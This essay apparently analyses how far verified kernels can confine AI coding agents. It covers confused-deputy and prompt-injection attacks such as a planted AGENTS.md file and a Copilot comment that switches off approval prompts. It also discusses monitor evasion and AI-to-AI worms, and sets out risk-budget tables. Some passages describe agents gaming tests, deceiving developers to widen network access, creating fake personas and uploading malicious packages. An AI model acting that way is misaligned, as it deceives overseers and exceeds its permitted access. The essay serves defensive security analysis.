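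2. The developer starts a release. The tool opens the password file with the developer's authority and adds it to the archive.
3. The tool publishes the archive, and anyone can download the password.

The agent never opened the password file, and the kernel's trace contains only permitted actions. The mistake is in the packaging tool, which combined a name from the agent with authority from the developer. For each request r, it should satisfy

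authority used for r ⊆ authority of whoever made r.

With capabilities, the agent would give the tool a handle for each file instead of a name, and the agent has no handle for the password file. The developer could also run the tool inside the virtual machine, which doesn't contain the password.

Handles help less when the more privileged program takes instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the coding agent was the deputy. A malicious library detected that it was running inside OpenAI's Codex and wrote a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex treats as trusted project instructions. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave this out of the summary of changes. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little risk because a malicious library is already dangerous. But the delay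 becomes part of the project's own code, so it would remain after the developer removed the library.

The deputy may also belong to someone else. In one of Anthropic's security tests in 2026, a Claude model with unintended internet access uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Willison, a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them ran this one, which sent the company's credentials back to Claude. A kernel that allowed uploads to PyPI would have allowed this upload, and its proof would have covered only the agent's side of the connection.

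Developers can at least check their own deputies, including the editor hooks described earlier. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) discusses research by Pillar Security in which a trusted program similarly ran a file that a sandboxed agent had written.

### Persuading the person who sets the policy

Suppose the kernel allows connections only to packages.example. The agent reports that eleven tests are failing because they need data from data.example, and asks the developer to add that host. The tests really are failing, because the agent has rewritten them to use that host, which belongs to an accomplice. The developer adds it, and the agent uploads the company's source code. The kernel's theorem is that for every list L and every trace tr produced under L,

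hosts contacted in tr ⊆ L.

It holds before and after the change, so it gives no protection against a bad list.

The kernel can stop the agent from changing the list directly. Dongol cites a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, where a comment in a source file made the agent switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. Storing that setting where the agent can't write would have stopped it from switching off the prompts. The agent could still ask a person to change the setting, and there is some evidence that agents will deceive people to get access. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its security tests had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

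NVIDIA recommends asking the user to approve each action that breaks the sandbox's normal limits, rather than letting one approval cover later actions. This works only if the prompts are rare, since users tend to approve them out of habit. A solver can list what the policy change would newly allow, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. In this example, the developer could also meet the stated need without changing the policy, by inspecting the test data, downloading it personally and putting it in the project.

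### The case for relying on proof

Researchers disagreed about how much proof could contribute to AI safety well before the events of 2026. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof offers the only guaranteed way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible or prove a false statement. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, since checking the proof takes little computation. They would extend this to physical equipment, with computer chips that run only programs carrying a proof of compliance and DNA synthesisers that work only when given a proof of safety.

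A mediating kernel illustrates their argument well, but a proof rules out only what its specification forbids. One of their simpler proposals is to prove that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. An agent that steals a password, or talks an employee into revealing one, could log in without violating that specification.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a more general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that tests are not enough for the most dangerous systems, because an adversary may find a failure that the testers missed, and a deceptive system may detect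 that it is being tested. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The proofs in Isabelle and Rocq have the same three parts. The world model is the description of the processor and its devices, the safety specification is the kernel's specification, and the verifier is the proof assistant. However, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. If the specification says that the agent opens only project files, all of these effects are inside the computer, but if it says that the agent harms nobody, the effects include whatever customers do with the software the agent writes.

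### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build accurate enough models for the broader claims. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Proving that a virus is harmless might require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Measuring the body's starting state would also be an enormous task.

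A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. That would be much easier to specify, though it would not stop someone from making a pathogen not on the list.

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives another answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can leave out detail as long as it allows everything that could really happen. Then

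real behaviour ⊆ modelled behaviour ⊆ safe behaviour.

For example, a model might establish only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer mode if reality departs from the model. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach aims for a measurable limit on risk and does not require a failure rate of zero.

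This answer works well for machines but badly for persuasion. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the same method for xv6 when they let their model disk complete requests in any order. But a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. A cautious model of the developer would have to assume that the developer might approve any request, and no useful limit on the policy would follow from that.

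Dickson's objections mostly do not apply to a kernel that guards files, sockets and keys. File descriptors and host names are already symbols, and the proof can start from the kernel's actual bytes, so nobody has to model a human body. Two objections do apply: the processor may not match its model, and the machine in use may not be the one in the proof. Cloud customers may be unable to check even the kernel's bytes. Dickson still recommends verifying code. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, also supports AI-assisted software verification, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

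Later work has settled part of the dispute. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro saw writing the code and the proof as the two hard steps, and hoped that AI would soon do both. The xv6 project showed that agents can now do most of the proving for a small operating system. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. The xv6 project also supports that doubt, because its agents chose poor abstractions and at one point proved crash safety only for a fresh disk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) made a similar distinction. It listed AI-written code and containment measures among the things people could try to verify, but said that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

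### Green's argument about obedient agents

Many security specialists blamed the 2026 breakouts of rogue AI agents on poor infrastructure. AI alignment researchers argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent will find a way out of any sandbox, so safety depends on the agent not wanting to leave. Green, a cryptography professor writing in September 2026, agrees with the security specialists that the AI companies had not contained their agents properly. The breakouts therefore don't show whether good containment would have worked.

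Ordinary virtual machines are probably not good enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly defeated a virtual machine. The tester blamed the amount of code open to attack, including features that look harmless, such as a display. A small verified hypervisor with few devices would address this weakness directly, so the arrangement recommended for the coding agent should use one if possible.

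Green's next argument is harder to answer with a proof. Useful agents need information, and the channels that supply it can also carry attacks. He compares this to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. Someone has to inspect everything that passes through, but there is too much for people to read, so the companies use other models to do it. The sandbox's security then depends on whether those models are trustworthy. Green notes that when METR's evaluators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack, it often uncritically adopted the attacking agent's point of view. Willison describes an attack on Auto Mode, Claude Code's model-based monitor, that reportedly worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

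A kernel that handles only a few kinds of request avoids part of this problem. It can check a package's name and checksum against a fixed list, which takes no judgement. Green's argument still applies in full to source code, emails and other free text, because no fixed rule can decide whether their content is harmful.

Green is most worried about agents that are too willing to follow instructions. One of OpenAI's agents had judged an attack on Hugging Face to be clearly unethical, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green also considers Meta's personal agent, Muse, which runs in a container without access to the user's credentials, with monitors outside the container. He likes the design but still expects a worm (a message that takes control of one agent and makes it send the message to others) to get through.

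Green fears a swarm of obedient agents that never leave their sandboxes and carry out orders from a person with no right to give them, though he doesn't conclude that sandboxes are useless. A proof about a kernel doesn't rule out such a swarm, because the policy may allow every request the agents make. The kernel could slow a worm by limiting which other agents each agent can contact.

Dongol's theory of relative integrity, published two months later, formalizes part of this worry. It compares the agent with a reference agent, so it needs no model of the physical world. Within the limits of the theory, the theorems hold however the attacker manipulates the model. But they assume that the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted content, and a coding agent often has to read a test's output before deciding what to do next. EchoLeak also passes the integrity test, since Copilot normally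 includes images in its answers, so Dongol needs a separate confidentiality property to reject it.

### How much access to grant

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. To decide how much a proof is worth, it helps to separate damage inside the permitted access from damage outside it:

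expected loss ≤ h × (D + p × E).

Here h is the chance that the agent becomes hostile or someone hijacks it, and D is the most damage it can do with its permitted access. p is the chance that a hostile agent breaks the confinement, and E is the extra damage it can then do. Verifying the kernel reduces p but does not change h or D.

Suppose h is 1% and E is $10 million. With invented but plausible values for the rest, the limits are:

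| Confinement | p | D | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | 10% | $50,000 | $10,500 |
| Verified kernel | 0.1% | $50,000 | $600 |
| Perfect kernel | 0 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Verified kernel, narrower access | 0.1% | $25,000 | $350 |

The first proof is very valuable here, but making the kernel perfect would save only another $100, while halving the permitted damage would save $250. As a rough rule, the company should improve the confinement while p × E is larger than D, then concentrate on narrowing the access.

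An average is a poor guide to losses that the company could not survive, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate h. The company should therefore also apply the stricter rule of assuming that the agent is hostile and granting it only access whose worst permitted use would cause a loss the company could absorb. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* similarly treats a sandbox as a choice about what the user is prepared to lose.

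Anthropic accepts more risk than this. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because safeguards and training have made failures less likely and the work is valuable. That seems reasonable for a service that people can restart, but it is much less reasonable for a key that signs automatic updates, since customers may install a malicious release before anyone notices.

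Applied to the coding agent, the stricter rule gives roughly these limits:

| Confinement | What a hostile agent could reach | Access to grant |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the agent's own software | Everything its account can reach | Public files on a disposable machine, with no credentials |
| Linux sandbox or ordinary virtual machine | Possibly the whole host | One project whose exposure the company could tolerate, with only short-lived credentials on the host |
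| Verified kernel, with configuration and deputies checked | Whatever the policy allows, plus covert channels | Confidential projects, capped payments, and signatures from a separate device after review |

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* gives a score of 3 out of 4 to limits that an operating system's kernel enforces and a program cannot undo, such as Landlock and seccomp. Both still belong in the table's second row because a flaw in Linux could defeat them.

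The company should also restrict outside communication as tightly as possible for an agent that reads both downloaded packages and confidential code. Such an agent already has two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", cited by Thoughtworks, in which untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication together make a leak likely. Allowing only a fixed list of packages restricts communication much more than allowing a connection to an approved host. Label tracking can block riskier requests once the agent has read something confidential.

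Other safeguards have to deal with the content of permitted requests. Before the signing device approves a release, a person should review the actual changes, because the agent's summary may leave something out, as the agent in NVIDIA's test was told to do. Changes to the policy should need a second person's approval and expire when the task ends. Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and monitoring them with other models can reduce h, but the company should not count on either to make a permission safe if its misuse would cause unacceptable harm.

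The company can also reduce D by releasing software gradually. If only 1% of customers receive a new version on the first day, an obvious fault will affect few of them. But a hostile agent could write code that stays harmless until everyone has installed it, so a gradual release does not replace the review.
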